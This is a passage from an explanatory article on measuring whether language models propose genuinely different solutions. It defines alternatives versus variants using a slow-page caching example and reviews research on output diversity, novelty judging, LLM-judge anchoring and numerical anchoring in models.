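Another definition is based on what the user gains: two outputs are functionally equivalent if someone who has seen one gains nothing from the other. A second description of the same cache, for example, is of no use to a developer who understood the first. This definition also explains why a high-level difference can be irrelevant. If the developer's problem is that customers see old prices, switching to prebuilt pages that are renewed once an hour won't solve it, even though they work on a different principle. A small change to the cache, deleting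 a record as soon as its price changes, would.

That example also shows where the definition fails. The small change is very useful, but it still changes the cache, and the developer asked for a different approach. Usefulness also varies between users. A beginner may gain a lot from a clearer explanation of the cache, and an expert who combined the queries last year gains nothing from the suggestion to do so.

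Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, use a related test, which is whether a user would perceive two responses as meaningfully different. They argue that this depends on the type of task, and distinguish eight types:

| Type of task | Example | What counts as a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
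| Many correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | Another option |
| Problem with one checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Another solution strategy |
| Problem or design task with many solutions | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Another solution strategy |
| Question about history or society | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
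| Creative writing | A riddle | Other creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Another view |

To check the taxonomy, the study had 22 people compare 105 pairs of responses. Half used their own sense of what counts as a meaningful difference, and the other half received the definition for that type of task. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the definitions seem to match what people already think. The study left out mathematical problems because the participants lacked the necessary skills. A person who can't follow two solutions can't tell whether they use the same strategy. Similarly, a developer who has never heard of prebuilt pages might mistake two brands of cache for two different approaches.

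The slow page is a design task, where a difference means another solution strategy. This rules out some mistakes, such as counting a change of tone as a new solution. But the taxonomy doesn't define "strategy", so an evaluator still has to decide whether prebuilt pages and the cache share one. The type of task can also be unclear. "What else could I do about this page?" is a request for a design, while "Should I keep this cache?" is a request for an opinion, and two replies to it could differ without proposing anything new. When models sorted the prompts into the eight types, Claude 4 Sonnet chose the correct type 86% of the time, and the much smaller Mistral-7B only 46%.

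### Difference in the decisions behind an answer

Another approach is to compare how someone could have arrived at each answer. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, built a system that breaks an open question into a tree of decisions. For "Should we fear death?", an early decision is whether to ask what death takes away from us or what it is like to face it. Each choice leads to further decisions and finally to an answer. A user can trace two answers back to the decision where they split. The trees for philosophical questions averaged 60 decisions and 140 answers.

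For the slow page, the first decision might be whether the shop should do the work when someone visits or when the data changes. Another is how old a price may be. Identifying these decisions makes a proposal easy to explain to the developer, who can see which one was settled without discussion by using a cache. It also helps distinguish answers that look alike. In the user study, one of the five philosophy students kept the answer that we should fear death, but rewrote the essay to distinguish several readings of the question.

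Another student asked whether being identical differs from being indistinguishable. In the first essay, the student answered yes, because two blocks of computer memory can hold the same data in different places. The student used the same example in the revised essay but answered no, because they now counted location as an observable property. A small decision can reverse an answer while most of the argument stays the same.

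A list of decisions doesn't show which ones matter most, though. Choosing whether a cache expires after an hour or a minute is a decision, and so is choosing whether to cache or prebuild. If every decision counts equally, a reply with three expiry times contains three different answers. Ye, Huang and colleagues also note that, in statistics, analysts who make different decisions can still reach similar conclusions. Two consultants might make different decisions about staffing, budget and other matters but recommend the same cache. The decisions therefore also need to be sorted into levels, with the choice of principle near the top.

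### New compared with what?

So far the comparison has been between two proposals, but people also call an idea "new" without saying what they are comparing it with. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before, and historically creative if nobody had it before. Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction for designs, but add a category in between for ideas that are new to one society but common in another.

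In CreativeMath, judges compared a model's solution first with the ones in the prompt and then with the other human solutions in the collection. A solution could differ from those in the prompt but already be known to people. A known method can still look new in the second comparison, because the collection comes from a website where competitors post their solutions, and nobody may have posted that one. It holds 14,223 solutions to 6,469 problems, or about 2.2 per problem. Sorensen and colleagues warn of the same problem in design, where a narrow set of reference ideas makes other ideas look more novel than they are.

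The developer asked for a solution different from the one shown. That is a simpler standard than either of Boden's senses of novelty, neither of which the developer needs. Historical novelty is far too strict, since standard advice can answer the request. Psychological novelty is closer, because the developer asked after running out of ideas, but it is unclear whose mind should count. The assistant usually can't know what the developer has already considered, and a language model's training data probably included all the standard approaches.

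A proposal should also differ from the model's own earlier ideas. If the model first suggests prebuilding the pages and then suggests prebuilding them with another framework, both suggestions differ from the cache, but the developer has received only one new approach. In a longer conversation, a proposal should also differ from anything the developer has already rejected.

### When there is no good alternative

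Sometimes a request for something different has no good answer. Jain and colleagues tested this with questions that have exactly one correct answer, mostly difficult factual ones. When given general instructions to vary their responses, models gave an average of two different answers over five attempts, at least one of which had to be wrong. When told that only one answer was correct, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently kept to one. These models are no longer current, but the problem came largely from the request, which asked for variety when only one answer could be right.

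Design problems rarely have only one solution, but constraints can leave almost no alternatives. Suppose the shop shows each customer a personal price, which rules out a single prebuilt page. The developer has already combined the queries, and another company runs the database and won't change it. The best reply may then be to keep the cache and adjust its expiry time. If an assistant proposes three other approaches anyway, it follows the instruction but wastes the developer's time.

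A fixated designer would also believe that there is no alternative. The students who saw a bicycle and went on drawing bicycles probably didn't think they were leaving anything out. An assistant that says there is no alternative is more credible if it names the other principles it considered and the constraint that rules out each one. The developer can then check the constraints and may find that one is negotiable.

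Ye, Huang and colleagues automate part of this search. Their system prompts a model to add a missing option to each decision, and the decision passes only if the model can't find a plausible option that doesn't just reword an existing one. The developer could run the same check on a list of principles for the slow page. Passing is limited evidence that the list is complete, because a model that missed an approach the first time may miss it again.

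### A working definition

An alternative is a proposal that could plausibly achieve the user's objective within the stated constraints without depending on the main idea of the shown solution. A variant may change the embodiment or details and could also achieve the objective, but it needs that main idea to do so.

An evaluator finds the main idea by completing the sentence "This solution achieves the objective by ..." as a specialist would, specifically enough to distinguish the solution from other standard approaches. The evaluator should do this before reading the proposals, because it is easy to adjust the wording afterwards to get a preferred result. For the developer's cache, the sentence could end with "keeping the results of queries from earlier visits and reusing them".

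Another cache product would not work without that idea, and neither would a new expiry time, so both are variants. The combined query still works without it, so it is an alternative. Pages that the shop builds when the data changes are also an alternative, because they don't depend on an earlier visit. A system that saves each page when the first customer opens it and shows the saved copy to the next customer does depend on an earlier visit, so it is a variant. Designs range gradually from caches to prebuilt pages, and this places the boundary at one point in that range. Another evaluator could reasonably place it elsewhere, but would have to say so in advance.

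"Plausibly" is a deliberately low bar. Sorensen and colleagues rate an early idea as certainly, possibly or not feasible, and its effect as major, minor or absent. An alternative needs to be at least possibly feasible and have some positive effect. The reply also has to describe it in enough detail for someone to judge both, so a vague suggestion to rewrite the site doesn't qualify.

If a proposal combines the cache with something else, the evaluator removes the cache and asks whether the rest would be enough on its own. Two proposals that share a new main idea count as one alternative. The evaluator should rate usefulness separately, because a variant can still be the best advice in the reply.

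## Measuring how far proposed options differ

The working definition classifies each proposal separately by comparing it with the developer's cache. Most published measures instead describe how varied a whole set of answers is. Three descriptions of prebuilt pages are all far from the cache, but they contain only one new idea, so the set has little variety. A reply that proposes another cache, a combined query and prebuilt pages is varied, even though the first proposal is close to what the developer already has.

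Diversity measures also differ in whether they compare ideas within one conversation (within-session diversity) or across separate conversations (between-session diversity). A model can have one without the other. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* asked models to name ten nouns as different from each other as possible. GPT-5.4 got the highest score for the distance between its words, yet 39 of its 40 lists included "quasar". None of the study's four word tests significantly predicted how much a model's answers vary when it receives the same prompt repeatedly. Within-session diversity matters more for the developer, but many of the published numbers measure between-session diversity.

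### Embedding distance

For a set of n answers with embeddings v₁ to vₙ, researchers usually average the embedding distance over all pairs:

average distance = [sum of (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)) over all pairs] ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

Suppose a reply proposes another cache product, a new expiry time and a combined query. The two cache proposals have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.6 to the combined query. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.3. Three proposals that all lie 0.3 apart would have the same average, so a researcher can't tell from it that two of these are nearly the same. The average also leaves out each proposal's distance from the shown solution, which has to be computed separately.

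Embedding similarity also depends on wording. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Brucks and Toubia, gives two examples from fitness product ideas proposed by people and models. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned features such as sensors, tracking and a companion app. One person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables every day, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day. These nearly identical ideas had a similarity of only 0.37 because the two people phrased them differently.

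The fruit example is clearly an error. The kettlebell example is less clear. If the main idea is "put sensors in exercise equipment", the jump rope is a variant and 0.71 looks about right. Even so, the two examples together make it hard to set a cutoff. If a similarity above 0.6 means "same idea", the two pieces of equipment count as one idea and the two fruit diets as two.

People tend to vary more than models in how they phrase their ideas, so embeddings make people's ideas look more varied than they are. Deng and colleagues found that the diversity gap between people and GPT-4o was two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as when measured with categories, though the groups ranked in the same order either way.

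Comparing one model with itself avoids the difference between human and machine style, but wording can still affect the result. If the prompt includes the developer's code, the model may mention function names from that code in every proposal. The proposals' embeddings would then be closer together even if the ideas had not changed.

Other evidence supports the use of embeddings. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics problems and used embeddings to reward reasoning unlike the model's other attempts. To check that the embeddings captured more than wording, they sampled pairs of solutions from the most and least similar thirds for each of 60 competition questions, with 64 solutions per question. They then used a language model from a different family to classify whether the two solutions in each pair took the same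 mathematical approach. It classified 77% of the similar pairs as the same and 91% of the dissimilar pairs as different, agreeing with the embeddings 84% of the time overall.

This check left out the middle third, where mistakes are most likely. Agreement was also lower for the shortest solutions (75%) than for the longest (92%), and proposals in chat replies are usually short. Still, embeddings seem able to rank pairs of answers to the same question by similarity, at least roughly, though they are less suited to deciding whether a particular pair shares an idea.

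The same study shows why it can be important to leave out wrong answers. To test whether training had produced more varied reasoning, Zhou and colleagues compared only pairs of correct solutions. Most of the untrained model's answers were wrong, so comparing all pairs would mainly have measured the variety of its mistakes. Among correct pairs, the share with different approaches rose from 11% to 22%, though there were only 25 such pairs before training and 51 after. Proposals for fixing a slow page need the same precaution, since three unworkable ideas can differ greatly from one another.

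### Counting distinct answers

Another method is to sort the answers into groups and count the groups. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) grouped answers that were functionally equivalent, meaning that a second answer gave the user nothing new. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and used 1,000 of them to train a small model to make the same judgement. A program then takes the answers in order and compares each one with a random member of every existing group. It adds the answer to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The number of groups among k answers is called distinctₖ.

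This count ignores quality, so Zhang, Diddee and colleagues also calculate what the answers are worth to a user who may stop reading at any point:

utilityₖ = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × [n₁u₁ + p·n₂u₂ + p²·n₃u₃ + … + pᵏ⁻¹·nₖuₖ]

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The user's patience, p, is the probability that they ask for one more answer, and the benchmark sets it at 0.8. The fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as the quality scores.

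Suppose the developer gets three answers. The first describes prebuilt pages and has a quality of 8, the second describes prebuilt pages in other words, and the third proposes a combined query and has a quality of 6. There are two groups, so distinct₃ is 2. The fraction is 0.2/0.488, or about 0.41, and the utility is 0.41 × (8 + 0 + 0.64 × 6), or about 4.9. If the combined query had come before the repetition, the utility would have been about 5.2, because the developer would have been more likely to read it. Three different answers of quality 8 would have a utility of 8.

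The benchmark has 1,100 prompts that each have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle" or a question about the best car to buy. When 20 models, mostly from 2024, answered each prompt ten times in separate conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76 distinct answers on average and GPT-4o gave 2.88. The very small Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74, but its utility was 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27, so much of its variety was probably of little use.

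The models varied their answers more when they could see their earlier ones. On 100 of the prompts, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues repeatedly asked each of three large models for a different answer within one conversation. The models then gave about as many distinct answers as eight people answering once each. Telling a model in advance to give every user a novel answer had little effect. So a model that repeats answers between sessions may still vary them within one. However, the earlier answers were the model's own, and an open question about cars has far more good answers than the problem of a slow page.

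The grouping is also imperfect. On 100 pairs kept aside for testing, the trained model agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, or 71% according to an appendix. The benchmark excluded requests for code, so agreement may be lower for software. The number of groups can also depend on the order of the answers. If a series of answers runs from a cache to prebuilt pages, each slightly different from the last, the count depends on which answers the program happens to compare.

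A researcher could adapt this method to the developer's request by treating the cache as an answer already given, so any equivalent proposal would receive no credit. The count would still include useful variants of the cache, such as deleting a cached record as soon as its price changes.

### Categories

Deng and colleagues compare ideas by what they contain, whatever the wording. They describe each fitness idea by the kind of fitness it concerns, the psychological need it serves and the form of the product. These three dimensions have 28 categories in total. A language model proposed an initial set of categories, which the researchers revised, and GPT-4o then gave each idea one category per dimension. The study includes this example:

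| Dimension | One idea | Another idea |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of fitness | Cardio and endurance | Strength and muscle |
| Psychological need | Progress and mastery | Progress and mastery |
| Product form | Subscription or coaching | Smart equipment |

The two ideas share a category on one of the three dimensions, so together they cover five different categories and form two different combinations. Their distance is the number of dimensions on which they differ, which is 2 out of a possible 3. For a larger set, the distance is the average over all pairs.

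A fourth measure tracks how quickly one person or model reaches new categories. It counts the categories covered so far after each idea and fits a straight line to those counts. If the counts after someone's first four ideas are 3, 4, 6 and 6, the line has a slope of 1.1, meaning that each idea adds about one new category. The maximum slope is 3, because a new idea can add at most one category in each of the three dimensions. Deng and colleagues treat a flatter slope as a sign of stronger fixation, and they found similar slopes for people and GPT-4o.

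A flat slope can have other causes, though. Someone who stays with a promising type of product may be developing it. The totals also grow with the number of ideas, so a fair comparison needs sets of the same size.

These categories only work for fitness products, and the slow page would need its own. One could classify proposals on three dimensions: when the shop does the work, which part of the system does it and how the proposal saves time. Moving the cache from a separate server into the web server's memory would change only which part does the work. Replacing the cache with a cleverer way of avoiding queries might change only how the proposal saves time. Both would have a distance of 1 from the developer's cache, although the first is a variant and the second could be an alternative. Equal weights are reasonable for measuring the spread of product ideas, but to find alternatives, a researcher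 would have to look at the dimension that contains the main idea.

### Rating a method part by part

Categories treat two ideas as either the same or different on each dimension. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, use degrees of difference. Their benchmark gives AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps) hard problems from science and engineering contests. To compare two solutions, a coding agent first reduces each to a summary and an outline of the algorithm, which removes superficial differences such as file names. GPT-5 then rates how much the methods differ in six respects, from 0 for essentially the same to 4 for a completely different approach. The distance is the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

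D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₆)/(6 × 4) × 100

Ratings of 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 add up to 12, which gives a distance of 50. A solution's novelty is its distance to the nearest known solution, or zero if it fails the validity checks. If a valid solution is 50, 71 and 33 away from three known ones, its novelty is 33. Using the nearest solution makes sense because a copy of one known method is still a copy, even if it differs greatly from the others.

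Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the distance measure on 50 sets of programs that do the same job. Programs that differed only superficially, for example in variable names, had an average distance of 1.0 from the original, while those labelled as using a different algorithm or implementation averaged 9.8. The ranking is right, but 9.8 out of 100 is low for programs with that label. Three graduate students rated eight of these sets and agreed with GPT-5 about which program was more different in six of them. GPT-5 gave a distance of zero to four of the eight supposedly different programs, but the students saw some difference in two of those four. GPT-5 also agreed with experts on all three sets of published AI methods, though only one expert rated each set. The method reliably ignored cosmetic changes in these tests, but it may miss some real ones.

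A very poor solution can also be highly novel. In a contest to classify images of cells, one agent's solution had a novelty of 83, the highest in the main experiment. It was valid but scored only about 0.09, while the best known solution scored 99.76. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore report performance separately and say that novelty counts only when a solution also performs well.

One agent was also asked explicitly for innovative solutions on three tasks, which is close to what the developer requested. Performance fell on all three. Novelty rose from 35 to 58 on a circle-packing problem and from 54 to 58 on one about sleep stages, but fell from 71 to 50 on the third. The paper reports that the request improved novelty, which is true of only two tasks. Three tasks are too few to tell whether such requests generally work.

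### Three hundred attempts by machine-learning agents

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested LLM judges, embedding distances and concept-based measures against the same human ratings. The raters judged AI agents' work on ten past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction programs. Each agent had eight hours and up to ten attempts per run. An attempt began with a new plan and ended when the program ran and received a score.

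Three students with experience in machine learning rated 300 attempts by how much each differed from all earlier attempts in the same run. They gave 0 to a routine change, such as changing how fast the program learns. A new combination of existing parts got 1, and new elements within the same framework got 2. An attempt with both a new combination and new elements got 3, and one that reframed the whole problem got 4. The raters agreed fairly well, with an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

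Bhushan and colleagues then computed how closely each automatic measure matched the human ratings. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the attempts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| LLM judge, GPT-5 | 0.73 |
| LLM judge, GLM-5 | 0.70 |
| LLM judge, DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.70 |
| LLM judge, Qwen3-235B | 0.69 |
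| LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.54 |
| Embedding distance to the nearest earlier attempt | 0.64 |
| Embedding distance to the centre of earlier attempts | 0.59 |
| Average embedding distance to earlier attempts | 0.50 |
| Distance of the attempt's concepts from earlier concepts | 0.54 |
| Share of concepts that are new | 0.51 |

The better judges did best, but the choice of formula also mattered. The embedding measures in the table range from 0.50 to 0.64, a larger difference than that between the best of them and GPT-5. Suppose an agent's fourth attempt nearly copies its first, at a distance of 0.05, and lies 0.55 and 0.60 away from the other two. Averaging these distances gives 0.40, which makes the attempt look novel, whereas the distance to the nearest attempt, 0.05, shows the copying. This may explain why the nearest-attempt measure matched the human ratings better than the average did.

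The uncertainty ranges for GPT-5 (0.68 to 0.78) and the best embedding measure (0.57 to 0.70) overlap slightly. GPT-5 did not favour longer attempts or its own work. Its correlation stayed at 0.68 or above when the researchers removed the examples, the rules for borderline cases or the step-by-step procedure from its instructions. But a judge costs more than an embedding measure because it has to read all the earlier attempts each time. A weak judge may not be worth the cost, since GPT-OSS-120B did worse than the two best embedding measures.

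Bhushan and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge how novel attempts were compared with the agent's own earlier work, and found that novelty fell over a run. It also fell for people who had entered the original contests, but more slowly. In one agent's written reasoning, the share of recorded behaviour that involved considering fundamentally different approaches fell from about 75% to about 25%, while the share that involved fine-tuning rose from about 15% to over 50%. In a contest on cassava leaf diseases, an agent produced its most novel approach on its fourth attempt, then kept refining it and got the same accuracy six times in a row.

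The agents were asked to get a high score, not to keep changing their approach, so what looks like fixation may have been a sensible choice to improve a program that worked. Attempts that were more novel than the previous one didn't reliably score better or worse, so the agents lost little by exploring less.

Novelty compared with other people's work is closer to what Boden calls historical creativity. To measure it, Bhushan and colleagues collected between 877 and 3,747 public solutions for each contest. They used embeddings to find the solutions most similar to an agent's attempt, then had GPT-5 rate the attempt against those on a scale from 0 to 4. Filtering first makes a large comparison practical, since a judge can't read thousands of solutions for every attempt.

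Solutions by people who won gold medals after a contest had ended had an average novelty score of 0.74. GPT-5 as an agent averaged 1.42, and its score rose over a run even as its attempts became more alike. The smaller Qwen3-32B scored 0.84 and 0.80 in two different set-ups, neither significantly different from the gold medallists' score. GPT-5 reached medal-level performance in only 21% of its runs, and Qwen3-32B in 11% with the better-documented set-up. Among the human medallists, by contrast, gold solutions were more novel than silver, and silver more novel than bronze.

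Solutions can easily score high on this scale by being irrelevant. Bhushan and colleagues rated solutions written for a different contest, and these averaged 2.39, well above the score of any agent that had worked on the right problem. The 300 human ratings also concern differences within a run, so they only indirectly support the comparison with medallists.

For the developer's request, these results favour using a strong LLM judge to compare each proposal directly with the shown solution. A separate check must test whether each proposal would work, because the most novel one might solve a problem other than the slow page.

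### Judges that see earlier scores

Factors other than answer order can also bias an LLM judge. Anchoring occurs when an earlier piece of information, classically a number, pulls a later judgement towards it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects judges by having eight models rate the same 20 texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt contained only the text and the rating instructions, a second added that the text was a revision, and a third also included an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number below 4, the threshold for an acceptable text, so it carried no information about the text's quality.

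Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw the earlier score. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate also fell by 22 percentage points. The effect was weakest for code reviews. Because the prompt added an attempt number as well as a score, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score. In a closer analysis of selected models, including this information affected ratings more than whether the earlier score was high or low within the tested range. The judges may therefore have treated it as a sign that the text had already failed once.

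These judges rated quality, but the same problem probably affects judgments of difference. In a separate test on company data, where the judge had to pick a category, showing it a wrong label from an earlier evaluation changed about 10% of its correct verdicts to that label. A judge told that an earlier reviewer called a proposal a variant could make the same kind of mistake. In the case Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, asking the judge to reason step by step or to ignore the earlier score did not reduce the overall effect on ratings. It is safer to leave out earlier verdicts, including the judge's own, so each proposal should be judged in a new conversation.

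### A study design for the developer's request

All of these measures need something to compare with. A study of the developer's situation could give the same model three versions of the prompt, each of which asks for three ways to speed up the product pages:

1. The task alone, which describes the slow pages but doesn't mention a cache.
2. The task with the shown solution, which adds the developer's cache code.
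3. The task with the shown solution and a request for approaches that are genuinely different from it.

Suppose the researcher runs each version in 100 separate conversations, which produces 300 proposals per version. An evaluator who doesn't know which prompt a proposal came from classifies it by the working definition. The following numbers are invented:

| Type of proposal | Task alone | Task and cache | Task, cache and request |
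|---|---|---|---|
| Based on a cache | 120 (40%) | 195 (65%) | 90 (30%) |
| Workable and based on another idea | 165 (55%) | 90 (30%) | 135 (45%) |
| Strawman | 15 (5%) | 15 (5%) | 75 (25%) |

In this example, adding the code raises the share of caches from 40% to 65%, so the effect of the shown solution is 25 percentage points. This effect isn't necessarily a fault, because the second prompt doesn't ask for anything different, and a model given the developer's code may reasonably suggest improving it.

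The request then reduces the share of caches to 30%, which is lower than without the code. But workable alternatives recover only to 45%, still 10 points below the first version, and strawmen rise from 5% to 25%. A researcher who counted only caches would miss that the request only partly restored the range of good ideas the model had before it saw the code.

The first version of the prompt is necessary because the model may favour caches even without seeing the code. Suppose a second model, again with invented numbers, proposes caches 65% of the time from the task alone, 65% with the code and 30% with the request. Its results match the first model's in the last two versions, but the code doesn't affect how often it proposes a cache. Only the first model would therefore suggest fewer caches if the developer left the code out.

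The choice of which solution to show the model also affects whether the study can detect fixation. If a model proposes a cache in 95% of its answers when given the task alone, showing it a cache can hardly raise that share, so even strong fixation would go undetected. The researcher should therefore repeat the study with a less common solution, such as prebuilt pages, presented as the developer's existing one.

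Adding the code also makes the prompt longer and reveals which programming language the shop uses, and either could affect the proposals. A control prompt could include code of similar length from the same shop that doesn't involve the cache, such as the part that displays the product description. Another could ask for unusual approaches without showing a solution. If strawmen were just as common in the responses to that prompt, the request alone would be producing them.

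A hundred conversations about one slow page give a good estimate of what the model does with that page, but are little help in estimating what it does with other problems. Kapetanovic and colleagues dealt with this by treating their 20 tasks as the independent cases, however many times each model had answered them. A study of alternatives should do the same, using a range of tasks that each have several known solutions.

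Proposals may need editing before the evaluator sees them, since a phrase like "unlike your current cache" reveals which prompt the model received. An LLM judge could do most of the classification if people check a sample with enough strawman proposals to test whether the judge recognises them.

The researcher should also count the replies that contain at least one workable alternative. The 135 workable alternatives in the last column could come from all 100 replies, with one or two in each, or from only 45 replies with three in each, which would leave 55 of the 100 developers with none.

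## Anchoring, fixation and mode collapse in language models

If an assistant suggests two similar ways to speed up a developer's slow page, the reply alone doesn't show why they are similar. If both involve caching, the developer's code may have influenced both suggestions, or the first suggestion may have influenced the second. The model may also suggest caching for most slow pages, whatever else is in the conversation. Researchers usually describe the influence of earlier text as anchoring or fixation. The general tendency to suggest caching is an example of mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few typical answers when many good ones exist.

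### Telling the causes apart

An experimenter can separate these causes by changing one part of the conversation at a time:

| Possible cause | Change to the conversation | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The shown solution | Replace the cache code with code that prebuilds the pages | Proposals shift from caches to prebuilt pages |
| The model's own earlier output | Replace the model's first proposal with a combined query | The next proposal shifts towards changes to the queries |
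| A learned preference for typical answers | Give the task alone in many new conversations and record only the first proposal | Most conversations begin with the same idea |

A learned preference isn't necessarily a fault, because a cache may be the best first suggestion. Comparing the model's suggestions with those of specialists, or of the same model before post-training, can help show whether the preference is a fault.

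The causes can also act together. A model with a learned preference for caches will often propose a cache first, and that proposal is then in the context when the model writes the next one.

### Numbers as anchors

Most experiments on how earlier text influences answers use numbers. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who had first seen the number 10 and 45% among those who had first seen 65.

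Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, put similar questions to six small open models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Gemma-2B (2024). The study computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and used the weighted average as the model's estimate. The combined results exclude the famous question about Africa because the models' training data might have included discussions of it. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the estimates by a median of about 7 points. The 20-point figure for people comes from a single question, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

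Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 100 questions. In 60 of them, the anchor concerned the question itself. For example, the model first answered whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimated the number. In the other 40, the anchor was irrelevant, such as a slot machine result before a question about a pelican's weight. The models answered each question 100 times per condition.

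For the relevant anchors, the study used an index from psychology:

anchor index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| ÷ |high anchor − low anchor|

Suppose the anchors are 500 and 2,500 fjords and the median estimates are 1,000 and 2,000. The estimates differ by 1,000 and the anchors by 2,000, so the index is 0.5. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues called a model anchored on a question if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For irrelevant anchors, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20% from the answer without an anchor.

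By these standards, Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode was anchored on 22% of the questions, DeepSeek-R1 on 25%, GPT-4o on 27% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 60%. Relevant anchors usually had more effect. GPT-4o, for example, was anchored on 37% of the questions with a relevant anchor and 13% with an irrelevant one. But both measures ignore direction, so they also count answers that moved away from the anchor.

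A relevant anchor can also carry information. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords probably doesn't think it has twelve, so a model that moves its estimate towards 2,500 may be making a sensible inference. The developer's cache is also an informative anchor, since it shows what kind of solution the developer can build and is willing to run.

An earlier study, *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023), found no anchoring in text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. The usual questions have answers the model might have learned, so the researchers had it estimate the lengths of random strings of 40 to 60 symbols. A line of code before each string set a variable to either a small number (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90). The average estimate was 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones.

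In another version, the line before the task contained a different string with its correct length. The estimates averaged 45.8 after a short string and 42.0 after a long one, the reverse of anchoring, so an item in the context can move an answer away from it as well as toward it. Perhaps the model compared the two strings, and 50 symbols seemed like a lot next to 20.

### Where in the network the anchor acts

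A language model processes its context through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Huang and colleagues looked for the anchor's influence in the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using ten questions on which that model was anchored. They used activation patching, which copies the internal values for one word at one layer from one run into another run with a changed prompt. If the answer changes a lot, that word mattered at that layer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, so they called the effect shallow.

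Anchoring doesn't act at the same layers in every model. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, each before and after instruction tuning. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine possible answers, and before each one they put a sentence about a slot machine that contained a number, the anchor. In the control prompts, they replaced the number with a string of X's of the same length. All four models' answers moved towards the anchor. Its influence was concentrated in the earlier layers of the Llama models, but was strongest from the middle layers onwards in the Qwen models.

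Owusu and colleagues also ranked the connections inside each model by how much they contributed to the effect. Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of the top 5% of connections, so a model seems to process both in much the same way. Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most. In the untuned Qwen model, its own top connections accounted for 92% of the effect for low anchors, while the tuned version's top connections accounted for only 29%. A repair that works on a base model may therefore fail on an assistant built from it.

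The size of the effect also depended on the question's format. In the tuned Qwen model, 66% of the questions showed the expected shift for both low and high anchors when there were nine options, but only 2% did when there were two. Since the results vary this much between two ways of asking for a number, they may not hold when a user asks for a design.

### Attempts to remove the effect

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of questions on which each model was still anchored:

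| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Telling the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Adding background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Giving the model a second turn to improve its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Contrasting the last layer with an earlier one (two versions) | 37.5%, 38.5% | 40.0%, 38.0% |
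| Having the model set a standard before it answers | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Only the last remedy helped much, and only for Llama. For Qwen, it reduced the effect of relevant anchors but increased that of irrelevant ones. The second turn made results worse for both models, perhaps because the anchored answer was then also in the context.

Huang and colleagues concluded that reasoning helps, since the two reasoning models had the lowest rates, but those models were also much larger than most of the others. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026), a study of six biases, found no model in its sample whose reasoning version was less biased. More deliberation didn't reduce anchoring. Asking models to restate the anchor before answering reduced anchoring on all five test items, although anchoring increased in one model, DeepSeek-V3, and the overall effect was not statistically significant.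 Restating an anchor puts it into the context a second time, so if this result holds up, repeating an anchor does not always strengthen its effect.

### From numbers to solutions

It is tempting to conclude from these experiments that a model will also stay close to a solution it has been shown. That argument has four steps:

1. A number in the context can move a model's numerical answers towards it.
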